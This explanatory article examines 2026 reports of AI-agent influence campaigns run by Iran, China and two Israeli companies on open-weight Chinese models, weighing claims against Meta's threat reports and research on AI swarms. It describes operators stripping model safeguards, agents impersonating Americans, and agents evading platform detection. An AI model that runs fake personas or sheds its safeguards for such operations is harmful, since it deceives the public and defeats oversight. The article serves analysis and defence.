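# Why the AI-agent influence campaigns of 2026 were called the first of their kind

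## What it means for AI agents to run an influence campaign

An influence campaign is a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and two Israeli companies had run such campaigns on social media with AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that operate software and carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that the campaigns needed very little human involvement. The phrase "first-of-their-kind" is the newspaper's own. The unnamed US officials it cited made a narrower claim, that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

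Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, polices much of this activity as "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the company has disrupted hundreds of these operations since it began reporting on them. It removes them for the deception, whatever they post, so even a true story can break the rule if the person posting it is invented. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), a test of how readily AI models help with propaganda, instead counts only one state's efforts to influence opinion in another. That would leave out a private company posting about an election in its own country.

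### The six stages and the work they take

Researchers divide influence operations into phases so that investigators can compare cases and find points at which to stop them. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) lists ten phases. *IO Factory* (2026), a system for simulating AI-enabled campaigns, uses a different set of ten. Six phases, simplified from models like these, are enough to judge the 2026 campaigns: planning, obtaining accounts, building personas, producing content, posting and replying, and coordinating and adjusting. This list leaves out hacking and testing platforms' defences, which not every influence operation attempts. The order is loose, and Nimmo and Hutchins note that operators skip phases. They put acquiring accounts before reconnaissance because an operator usually needs an account to look around a social network.

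Planning means choosing an audience and a message, and much of the work is reading. Staff at the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" in Saint Petersburg, tracked the size of American social media groups, how often they posted and how many comments their posts drew, according to US Department of Justice findings cited by Nimmo and Hutchins. AI models now help with planning too. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

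Obtaining accounts is clerical work. Each account needs an internet connection that doesn't give the operator away, and usually an email address or phone number for verification. Some operators buy accounts instead of registering them. Meta found a network aimed at France and several African countries that had apparently bought some of its fake profiles from account farms, which sell them in bulk. The operator then gives each account a persona with a name, a face and a biography, and sets up matching profiles on other sites in case anybody checks. For PeaceData, a fake news site that the Internet Research Agency ran in 2020, operators invented editors and recruiters with computer-generated faces and maintained profiles for them on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn.

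Quelle and colleagues describe earlier operations as limited by the cost and speed of producing content by hand, which required large budgets and many staff. PeaceData's operators hired freelancers through job sites and LinkedIn to do much of the writing, paid them through PayPal and never told them who the client was.

Posting takes more work when the operator cares who reads the result. Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, often posted videos without even a hashtag to draw an audience. Replying to particular people takes more work because someone has to find the post, understand it and write an answer that fits. The Saint Petersburg operation used hundreds of workers to run its bots and fake accounts, according to Swed and Giemza in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*.

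Throughout a campaign, somebody decides which accounts push which message, watches what draws a response, and replaces whatever the platform removes. The tools can be simple. In 2018, a Mexican operator showed on video how a spreadsheet coordinated automated Twitter activity. When Twitter took down one of Spamouflage's personas, the operators acquired older accounts, gave them the same name and picture, and carried on.

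All this labour did not guarantee an audience. During the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to illustrate how cost, pace and the number of attempts people can make limit human-run operations. But the poor reach may have had other causes, so more people or software would not necessarily have improved it.

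### From a chatbot to an agent

When a person uses a chatbot to help reply to a political post from a fake account, the person does most of the work. The operator logs in to the account, scrolls until a suitable post turns up, copies it into a chat window and asks for a reply in the voice of, say, a retired teacher from Ohio. The operator then reads the chatbot's reply, perhaps fixes a phrase, and pastes it under the post. If a stranger answers an hour later, someone has to notice and repeat the process.

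In a chatbot-assisted operation, the model writes or translates, and people post and manage the accounts. In 2024, OpenAI found that operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel were using its chatbot, ChatGPT, largely for this kind of help. Their uses included writing social media comments in several languages, inventing names and biographies for fake accounts, creating cartoons and other images, and debugging code (Michigan Public, 2024).

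The operator of an AI agent describes the persona and the goal once, and the model then works through software that can open pages, type and click. The software gives the model the contents of a page, the model outputs an action, such as opening a thread or submitting a reply, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This cycle then repeats. A stored record of earlier posts helps keep the persona consistent, so an account posing as a retired teacher still does so the next day. If a stranger answers, the answer becomes new input, and the agent can reply without a person at the keyboard. The operator now only has to set the goal and check in occasionally.

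Much automation falls in between. A fixed script can collect new posts, send each to a model for a comment and publish the result with no person involved, while the model decides only the wording. A campaign with little human involvement may therefore contain no agent. Meta describes a commercial network in Israel that connected its fake accounts to an AI company's service to automate comments at scale. This is evidence that machines posted machine-written text, but not that a model chose what to do next.

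### What open weights change

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. If a developer keeps them private, customers usually reach the model through servers where the provider can record requests, look for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. The Times, like many people, calls such models "open-source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most of them come without the training code and data that the term strictly implies.

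When someone running fake accounts uses a model on private hardware, its developer sees no logs and cannot shut it off. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, made this point to the Times, according to a reprint of its article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). The developer also cannot recall a model after releasing it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can go on using it. Social media companies can still act against the fake accounts, because those are on platforms they control, such as Facebook or X.

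Open weights also weaken safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model or remove its filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people have already removed them from many models. US officials told the Times that the operators had turned safeguards off in most of the 2026 cases.

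Removing the safeguards probably helped them more at some stages than at others. Quelle and colleagues left the safeguards in place and asked 17 models for social media content promoting claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. They worded the request four ways and never mentioned disinformation. The share of responses that restated the claim intact or made it more harmful ranged from 9 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7 percent for Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it was 44.5 percent. An operator who only wants text can therefore often get it from a model with its safeguards in place. The test did not cover requests to register hundreds of fake accounts. Models seem likelier to refuse those, so removing the safeguards would matter more there.

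The computers don't need to be special either. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) showed that small models on ordinary hardware can produce coherent political messages in the voice of an assigned persona, and concluded that influence operations can now run "end-to-end" on such machines. But the demonstration covered only making and evaluating content. For the 2026 campaigns, "end-to-end" has to include every stage, from obtaining the accounts to coordinating what they post.

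### Swarms and degrees of independence

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues had already named the more extreme possibility, a malicious AI swarm. They define it as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
- They pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people reply.
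- They need minimal human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts relied on repetition, rigid scripts and schedules that people set by hand. Hundreds of agents that open accounts and post on four platforms would meet part of the definition. To meet all of it, they would also have to remember earlier exchanges and change their approach when readers object.

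*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, makes the idea easier to apply to real cases. It treats the defining features of a swarm as matters of degree and ranks AI-enabled operations in four levels. It does not count a flood of AI-written posts as a swarm, nor a set of accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule, nor a team of people who manage many accounts with AI help.

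| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content production | People use models to write, translate, summarize or vary messages |
| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Many accounts keep distinct identities and spread aligned content, largely under human direction |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigning | Agents respond to engagement, change messages or targets and coordinate across accounts, with less supervision |
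| 4. Goal-revising swarms | Agents also change intermediate objectives, redistribute tasks and sustain the campaign through feedback |

The important step is from level two to level three, where software takes over adjustments that people used to make. The paper appeared in October 2026, weeks after the Times report, and found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. It describes level four as speculative and predicts that mixed teams of people and AI will come first. The two publications could both be right, because agents could do nearly all the work of a crude campaign without the memory and adaptation that make a swarm.

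The ladder measures independence, and a campaign can cover many stages with little of it. A fixed program that registers accounts, fills in profiles and posts on a schedule without adapting to anything would be at level two. Agents that revise their messages in response to readers could reach level three even if a person bought their accounts for them.

### Four things "new" could mean

Whether a campaign is the first of its kind depends on how the kind is defined, and the Times report suggests four possible definitions. One is a campaign in which agents handle every stage. The officials describe agents doing everything from creating fake accounts to coordinating messages, but this does not establish who did the planning, and a person may well have picked the audience and the cause. Under this definition, an earlier operation would count as a precedent only if its software had handled about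 as much of the campaign, so automated writing alone would not qualify.

A campaign could also be new because people did very little of the work, measured by the hours they spent and the decisions they made. This could be true even of a campaign that bought its accounts. But simple bots have always run unattended, so the claim is interesting only if the agents did things on their own that used to need a person, such as keeping up one side of an argument.

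Running a campaign with AI agents also means working at a speed and scale that people could not easily achieve. Large totals alone are weak evidence of this. The Moscow-based Pravda network, some 150 websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, as Quelle and colleagues note, so high volume was not new in 2026. It is more useful to compare a campaign's output with what the same number of operators could have produced by hand in the same time.

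Finally, the models were open and Chinese. Openness changes what an operator can get away with, for the reasons above. The country of origin does not change how an agent works, and an operator looking for a free open-weight model in 2026 might easily have ended up with a Chinese one, since Chinese developers had become particularly important suppliers. But the country matters a great deal to how the claims are worded. An earlier campaign that agents ran end to end on an American model would undercut the newspaper's "first-of-their-kind" but not the officials' statement about Chinese models.

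## What officials and researchers told The New York Times

Unnamed US officials told The New York Times that the campaigns were among the first of their type. The researchers Kyle Chan of Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology spoke on the record. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company behind one of the campaigns, gave its own explanation. The newspaper described much of what the agents did without attributing it to a source.

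### The claims and their sources

According to the Times, the operators took Chinese open-weight models and built agents on them. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. They then filled the accounts with posts about politics and current events and coordinated their messages, as The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) recounts in a summary from the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The main claims bear on different senses of "new":

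| Claim | Who made it | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts, posted and coordinated | The newspaper | Agents covering most or all stages |
| The campaigns needed very little human involvement | The newspaper | How little people did |
| The campaigns ran at a speed and scale that people could not "easily achieve" | US officials | Speed and scale |
| Operators had turned safeguards off in most cases | US officials | The use of open models |
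| This was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models handled every stage | US officials | Agents covering every stage, on Chinese models |

The agents were described as obtaining accounts, producing content, posting and coordinating. The Iranian accounts also had personas, posing as ordinary Americans living in major cities. Nothing in the description shows an agent planning a campaign.

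The officials' claim about speed and scale is harder to assess. The Internet Research Agency's operation in Saint Petersburg had a human workforce of about the same size, in the hundreds, so a determined state could match the number of agents with people. Any gain would have to come from how few people supervised the agents or how much each agent did. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* mentions thousands of fake accounts, but neither it nor the Express Tribune gives a posting rate or a number of staff, and nobody can work out the output per operator without those figures.

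Officials told the Times that operators had turned off the models' own safeguards. The Jerusalem Post's retelling said instead that developers altered the models so that the agents could evade safeguards "designed to verify users", which sounds more like the checks that social media platforms run. These are separate barriers. Retraining a model can stop it from refusing to register a fake account, but Instagram may still ask for a phone number, which the agent has to supply. The Times version is therefore evidence about the models, but not much evidence about how well the platforms' defences worked. "Most cases" may also mean that some operators got what they needed with the safeguards on.

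The Times also reported that the campaigns were crude. The Express Tribune repeats that judgment but takes the campaigns seriously because they showed how publicly available AI could automate work that used to need many people. The crudeness is also evidence against an adaptive swarm, because agents that learned from readers' reactions would probably have become less clumsy over time.

### "First-of-their-kind" and "one of the first times"

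The officials' statement is much narrower than the newspaper's headline. "One of the first times" allows for earlier cases. The statement is also limited to Chinese models and to campaigns in which agents handled every stage, so it would exclude an operation whose agents did everything except open the accounts.

If someone had already run an end-to-end campaign in 2025 with agents built on a Chinese model, the headline would be wrong, but the officials would still be right, because they said only that the 2026 campaigns were among the first of their kind, and even a fifth case could be. The officials would be wrong only if such campaigns were already common or if the 2026 agents did not handle every stage.

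The second objection has some force. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company had bought its accounts and handed them to agents, so the agents apparently did not create the accounts in that campaign. The Express Tribune words the claim more cautiously, with agents used in "nearly the entire process", and attributes it to researchers as well as officials. That wording fits Sellek's description better than "every stage". The officials may also have been thinking mainly of the Iranian or Chinese campaign, for which "every stage" could be accurate.

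Other outlets broadened the claim. The Jerusalem Post attributed "one of the first times" to US officials, but its subheading called this the first time Chinese models had been used this way. On the Israeli news site ynet, אדלסון (2026) wrote in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד* that states and private companies had for the first time begun to run fully autonomous campaigns, with bot armies that no longer needed a human operator, though the next sentence said humans contributed "almost" nothing. The officials quoted in the Times did not make ynet's claim.

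### Who ran the campaigns

Investigators from US intelligence, the tech industry and security research concluded that state-backed actors were behind the Iranian and Chinese campaigns, and that private companies ran the two Israeli ones. "State-backed" could mean a government office, a contractor following instructions, or a group that takes state money but chooses its own messages. The difference matters for holding a government responsible, though it hardly matters for a judgment about new technology.

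The Iranian campaign has been described in more detail than the other state-backed one. Its accounts criticized the Republican Party, shared popular memes and tagged politicians and reporters. According to The Express Tribune, they were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers. The accounts attracted some attention, but the follower count doesn't show how many followers were real Americans, how many read the posts or whether anyone changed their mind.

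The Times said very little about the Chinese campaign. The Express Tribune and the Jerusalem Post, which retold its report, give no target, number of accounts, audience or sample of what the agents posted. The headline names both China and Iran, but there is far less public evidence for the Chinese campaign. Investigators may have been holding details back, or the campaign may have been small.

The word "Chinese" in the story also refers both to the developers who made the models and to the state-backed actors who ran one of the campaigns. IntelEye used DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to comment on Israeli politics, and no one has suggested that Beijing was involved. Releasing a model for anyone to download does not make a company a participant in what other people do with it.

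### What unnamed officials can establish

Intelligence officials seldom explain on the record how they traced an operation, because the method may stop working once the operators know about it, so their anonymity is not a sign that their claims are weak. When reporters from a major newspaper attribute a statement to several unnamed officials, readers can reasonably conclude that people with access to government analysis believed it.

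They cannot check much beyond that. They do not know whether the officials studied the accounts themselves or read somebody else's summary. Nor do they know what convinced investigators that an agent, rather than a person or a fixed script, had decided what to do next. A Facebook post looks the same in all three cases, so the difference is difficult to tell from outside. Server records, seized computers or an operator's own messages could settle the matter, but the officials did not say publicly that they had any of these.

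It is even harder to establish this way that the campaigns were the first of their kind. Only someone who had searched for earlier cases could support that claim, and the officials did not describe such a search. Their cautious wording requires less proof and may reflect this problem.

Officials also choose what to emphasize, and their emphasis on Chinese models reflects their own concerns as much as how the agents worked. Washington competes with Beijing over AI, and an official who favours tighter limits on Chinese models has a reason to mention where these models came from. The detail can still be accurate. IntelEye confirmed that it had worked with DeepSeek, though it described the work as defensive research.

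Several reports based on unnamed sources may all rest on the same evidence. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), a Bloomberg article, also relied on people who asked for anonymity because the analysis they discussed was not public. The article credits the Times and The Washington Post with first reporting on US intelligence analysis of foreign influence campaigns. If the sources for all three outlets had read the same analysis, their agreement would add little evidence.

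Some of the four campaigns are better documented than others. IntelEye has acknowledged its part, and Meta has published its own account of the Iranian network. Little is publicly known about the Chinese campaign beyond what the investigators told the Times.

### Chan on control, Crichton on detection

Chan argued that a developer cannot stop an operator who runs its model on private machines. אדלסון likewise reports in ynet that no technology company can "pull the plug" on a downloaded model.

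A developer that loses control of a model also loses evidence about how it is used. OpenAI and Anthropic can report on influence operations because the operators' requests pass through their servers. Drozdiak cites several such disclosures, including Anthropic's finding that Russian and Iranian actors had tried to use Claude to build networks of fake profiles and news sites. When a model runs on the operator's own computer, no company has an equivalent record, so the evidence has to come from social media platforms, intelligence agencies or the operator. This helps explain why so much of the Times report relies on officials. It also makes it harder to be sure that any campaign was the first, because an earlier one that used an open model might have left no trace with the model's developer.

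The same disclosures show a limit to Chan's argument. State-backed operators kept using ChatGPT and Claude even though the companies could catch them and sometimes did, so an operator does not need an open model to get help from AI. An open model does protect an operator from losing the tool halfway through a campaign, which matters more when agents run the whole campaign than when a person needs an occasional paragraph translated.

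Crichton was more concerned with detection. He expected agent-led campaigns to become more common as the technology spreads. Besides offering scale, agents can "blend in and look more like a human user," The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying. Repetition and rigid schedules have often exposed older networks of fake accounts. An agent can word the same point differently on each account, answer a question about last night's game, and post nothing during the hours when the person it is impersonating would be asleep.

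This seems to conflict with the report that the campaigns were crude, but Crichton was describing what agents can do, not how well these ones performed. Investigators also find clumsy campaigns more easily than skilful ones, so the known cases could be cruder than the unknown ones, and the campaigns of 2026 may only be the first that anybody noticed. A less alarming explanation is that agents still did this work badly. Sellek said that IntelEye's agents, which left comments to increase engagement, had not been very successful. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

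### Fears for the midterm elections

The Times report appeared about six weeks before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and officials worried that operators would use the same methods on American voters. They had some reason to worry, because the Iranian campaign's agents had already posed as Americans and criticized one of the two main parties. But the agents did this in the first half of the year, well before most people were thinking about how to vote.

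The worry was still unconfirmed by mid-October. Drozdiak reported that US adversaries had used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad, and that officials and researchers feared the same tactics in the midterms, but it "wasn't clear they were currently doing so". The article opens with a stronger claim, that Russia, Iran and China were using AI to boost their disinformation efforts ahead of the vote. Both can be true if foreign states were using AI in some way but nobody could yet say whether they were using their most ambitious methods in the midterms. The caveat concerns planning with commercial chatbots, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the Times report about agents built on open Chinese models.

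Bloomberg's sources were more certain that foreign campaigns of some kind had begun. They said Russia had been the most aggressive in trying to influence the midterms and was working to discredit individual lawmakers who had supported Ukraine. China-backed efforts focused on races that mattered for US-China policy, and Iranian ones tried to undermine faith in the electoral system. The sources knew of no foreign attempt to interfere with voting infrastructure or vote counts. The Times report does not list Russia among the operators, so officials had not linked the most aggressive country to campaigns that agents ran from end to end.

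A Chinese Embassy spokesperson told Bloomberg that China opposed spreading disinformation for political purposes and using cybersecurity issues to smear the country. The Russian Embassy did not reply, and Bloomberg could not reach Iran's mission to the United Nations.

### What lawmakers and researchers added

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, called the use of AI "a significant evolution in the threat". He told Bloomberg that the tools could help foreign actors plan operations, identify audiences and make their interference more effective. Warner was describing help with planning, the stage the Times report covers least. His statement supports the view that AI had become more useful to the people who run campaigns, but not the stronger view that it had made them unnecessary.

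Bret Schafer, who directs research on information operations at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, came closer to the language of the Times. He was concerned about how easily someone could now use AI agents to run an entire campaign, from reconnaissance to creating and distributing fake content, but he cited no particular campaign. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another think tank, said Russia and the others had used AI this way in Europe and saw no reason they would not do the same in the United States. That is a sensible basis for precautions, but she was inferring motive, not describing a campaign observed in the United States. None of the people Bloomberg quoted identified a specific agent-run campaign against the midterms.

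The operations that OpenAI disclosed in October differed from the agent campaigns because they depended on people at the decisive points. In one, Russian operators used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank and hired employees who did not know whom they were working for, to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. In another, Iranian operators used AI tools to polish articles and pitches to editors, and about a dozen online outlets published the results. Chatbot-assisted operations therefore continued alongside any run by agents.

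The US government had become less able to find such campaigns and warn people about them. The Trump administration had dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, an intelligence office that dealt with covert foreign propaganda, saying their work curtailed free speech. "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down," Schafer said. White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis replied that the administration was taking decisive action to protect elections, citing prosecutions, infrastructure security and the protection of vulnerable voters.

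DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, described the same decline for Nextgov, a news site about government technology. Cooperation between federal officials and their state and industry partners had weakened just as AI made deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread. By 1 November, CNN was reporting, based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts, that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). With fewer people looking and weaker ways to share findings, the lack of a public warning about agents would be poor evidence that there were no agents.

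CNN also described the Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts that US intelligence was tracking as "familiar". That does not have to conflict with "first-of-their-kind", because the novelty in the Times report lay in the method. A campaign can have a familiar sponsor and aim while software does the work that employees used to do.

Some lawmakers looked to companies to fill the gap. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in late October, senior Democrats on intelligence and election oversight asked social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against foreign influence campaigns, false voting information and deceptive AI content. If Chan is right, only the social media companies' safeguards could do much against agents built on open-weight models that operators had already downloaded.

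The following day, Warner and Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut told reporters about Russian disinformation and more targeted Chinese influence, according to *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Their account broadly matches what Bloomberg's unnamed sources had said a week earlier. They also reported better access to intelligence under Jay Clayton, the new intelligence chief.

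### A foreign operation that researchers did identify

One foreign operation against a midterm candidate did become public before the vote. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared online, falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The social network analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a long record of fake whistleblower videos. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

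The video was probably made with AI, and the next morning Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated the accusation to people who asked about it. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may not have planned for the chatbots to repeat it. Otherwise the method was old, and the group had tried almost the same thing against Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, in the previous election cycle.

The video reached roughly ten times as many people in a day as followed the Iranian accounts over several months. The comparison is rough because viewing a video is different from following an account, but it suggests that an operation did not need hundreds of agents to find a large audience. The figures don't show whether either operation changed many votes. In October, DiResta accepted that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but still considered their effect on public opinion an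 open question.

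## What Meta and other observers recorded

Meta published its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) in August, the month before the Times report. Meta's report deals mainly with the first half of the year, when the Iranian campaign was active. It covers Facebook and Instagram, two of the four platforms on which the agents reportedly opened accounts. TikTok, Google and several research companies also published findings relevant to the officials' claims. Nearly all this evidence reveals more about the accounts than about the software behind them, because of how investigators find a network.

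### How a platform finds a network

Meta's investigators look for shared behaviour, technical traces and links to accounts they already know. In a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, one cluster of accounts posted identical messages in rapid succession, which suggested a script. A Russian network aimed at Hungary revived dormant Pages and renamed them simultaneously just before its campaign began.

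A platform can record the internet address and device used for each login. Operators try to disguise both, often with proxies, servers that relay traffic so it seems to come from somewhere else. Payments can also leave traces. One Russian network aimed mainly at France paid for its advertisements in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

Once investigators identify a few accounts, they can follow links to others. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Meta found about 300 Iranian accounts and pages in late 2025 because they acted together and had links to earlier Iranian operations. TikTok similarly combines signals from its own platform with activity elsewhere and tips from outsiders.

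Better writing does little to hide these signals, because even a fluent, unique comment is posted from a device, at a particular time, and through an account that someone had to obtain. Meta therefore considers the signals "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI".

The software operating an account is harder to identify than an AI-made picture. Investigators can examine the picture itself, but a comment looks the same whether a person, a script or an agent posted it. Very fast or regular posting suggests automation, but a script and an agent can post on the same schedule. Meta could therefore say that every network in its August report used generative AI somewhere, from profile photos to fully automated content production, but it usually did not specify what was operating the accounts.

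AI developers have a different record from social networks, the requests that operators make to their models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that OpenAI traced seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles to the Iranian operation it disclosed in October. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covers the operators' internal reporting, which would never appear on a social network. Social networks and AI developers can combine their records. For example, Meta found the Russian network behind a fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute", after OpenAI shared information with it.

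### The Iranian accounts

The ninth case study in Meta's report describes 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran and aimed at the United States. They closely resemble the Iranian campaign in the Times report:

| Detail | The Times | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Everyday Americans in major cities | Activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta |
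| Content | Memes and anti-Republican views | Memes and anti-Republican views, plus the Israel-Palestine conflict and immigration |
| Public figures | Tagged journalists and politicians | Tagged journalists and politicians to propose collaborations |
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400, on Instagram |
| Role of AI | Agents generated the accounts | AI generated some of the content |

These are very probably the same accounts, though I infer that from the matching details and could be wrong. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* adds some support. It quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying the company had shared information about the operation with US law enforcement, so officials could have learned of the accounts that way. But Meta's published description never mentions agents, so if the officials did start from Meta's findings, they needed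 other evidence for their claims about agents.

The reported sizes are also hard to reconcile. The Times described hundreds of agents working on four platforms in all the campaigns combined. Meta's case study lists 35 accounts on two platforms and, unlike most of the report's other case studies, mentions no presence elsewhere. The Iranian share of the agents may have been small, several agents may have worked on each account, or Iran may have had other accounts that Meta did not describe.

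A few people could run 35 accounts by hand. Four people with about nine accounts each, spending twenty minutes a day on every account, would each work three hours a day. In March 2026, PolitiFact quoted a statement that described Iranian campaigns as creating their accounts "by hand". Meta's description of another Iranian network, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan, doesn't point to agents either. That network had about 77,200 followers on Instagram, and its operators kept separate staff and devices for each of their invented media brands.

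Axios said the tactics used on Americans were not "especially novel" and found the number of followers more notable. The operators sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose joint content, but none agreed. Meta estimated that the campaign's reach was "moderate" and called the engagement "meaningful but limited".

None of this rules out agents, because software could have opened the accounts, chosen whom to tag and written the messages without leaving signs that Meta would recognize as an agent's. But Meta described automation in another case in the same report, so the lack of any mention here is slight evidence that agents did not run the whole Iranian operation. If the match is right, a small team could have run the best-documented state campaign in the Times report, and the claim that agents ran it depends on what officials and researchers told the newspaper.

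### The Israeli network for hire

The clearest example of automation in Meta's case studies was a commercial operation run from Israel. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and believes the operation worked for several clients. The accounts targeted France, the United Kingdom, Australia, Iran, Togo, Gabon, Angola and the United States. About 248,000 accounts followed one or more of the Instagram accounts.

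The operators called their method "Mother-Child". A main account posed as a local news source, religious organization or group of activists. Clusters of cheaper fake accounts then commented on its posts to make them look popular and get the platform to show them to more people. The operators connected these accounts to an AI company's service through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, so that the model could write a comment to suit each post. The network spent only about $100 on advertising, so it relied heavily on this artificial engagement.

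Before France's 2026 municipal elections, the operators created brands to attack candidates and spread stories about the "Islamization" of France. They also directed a small cluster of bots at the New York mayoral campaign. Nothing in Meta's description shows a model choosing the targets or changing the strategy, so the network seems to fit level two on the scale of independence proposed by Schroeder and colleagues.

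Nothing public so far ties the network to either Israeli campaign in the Times report. IntelEye's accounts discussed Israel's own politics, and Israel is not among the eight countries on Meta's list. Too little is known about the other company's campaign to compare it with the network. The use of an API also differs from accounts of operators running models on private hardware, but the model could still be a Chinese open-weight one, because companies sell access to those through APIs too.

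Meta reported the targets, methods and number of accounts of the Iranian and Israeli networks that used AI, but left out most of what someone would need to judge how independently the software worked, such as the model's name and how often people stepped in. The Times wrote more broadly that Meta had identified the campaigns using AI "without providing details".

### No Chinese network in the August cases

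In its August case studies, Meta traced networks to Russia, France, Spain, Bulgaria, Iran, Israel and Ukraine but none to China, so no case in the report can be compared with the Chinese campaign that the officials described. Since Meta began publishing these cases, it has traced fewer networks to China (14) than to Russia (53) or Iran (41).

The gap does not mean that Chinese operations had stopped. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* noted that the company's previous threat report, published in March, had covered networks from Russia, Iran and China. Google's *TAG Bulletin* reported that the company closed 3,715 YouTube channels in the last quarter of 2025 in a single investigation of operations linked to China. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group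 wrote comments and made images blaming AI data centres for families' higher electricity bills.

The Chinese campaign may be missing from Meta's August report for ordinary reasons. Meta may have removed the accounts after the period the report covered, or treated them as routine fake accounts without linking them into a network. Or the agents may have worked mostly on X and TikTok.

Other public lists might not show whether agents ran a campaign. A typical entry in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) gives the number of channels, the country they were linked to, their language and the side they took. One entry records 110 YouTube channels linked to Chile that criticized one candidate in Colombia's presidential election and supported another. Readers cannot tell from the entry whether agents ran those channels.

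### What Meta wrote about automation

The Times accurately quoted Meta on a "technically significant development" and on systems that work "with minimal human intervention", but Meta claims less in its full sentences than these phrases suggest.

In the first, operators were "experimenting with" AI and other software to automate the creation and distribution of content at scale. Meta said it had disrupted several networks doing this, so the experiments were real, but "experimenting" does not describe an established way of working. The phrase "AI- and software-based tools" could also include ordinary scripts. The sentence covers only producing and distributing content, not planning campaigns or obtaining accounts.

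The second quotation leaves out the last four words of Meta's phrase "minimal human intervention per unit of output", which change the claim considerably. Suppose five people each work eight hours a day. If they write 200 comments a day by hand, each comment takes twelve minutes of human labour. If software lets them post 40,000, each takes under four seconds, but the same five people still work all day. Meta's phrase could describe that office as well as one where agents run everything and a person checks in once a week. It is good evidence that automation raises output, but weak evidence that the campaigns needed few people.

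Meta also wrote that its findings "suggest" AI was changing from a tool for making content into infrastructure, part of systems that "can produce, adapt, and distribute" it. Adapting content may mean only fitting a comment to the post above it, as the Israeli network did. That is less demanding than what an agent does when it notices an argument failing and tries another.

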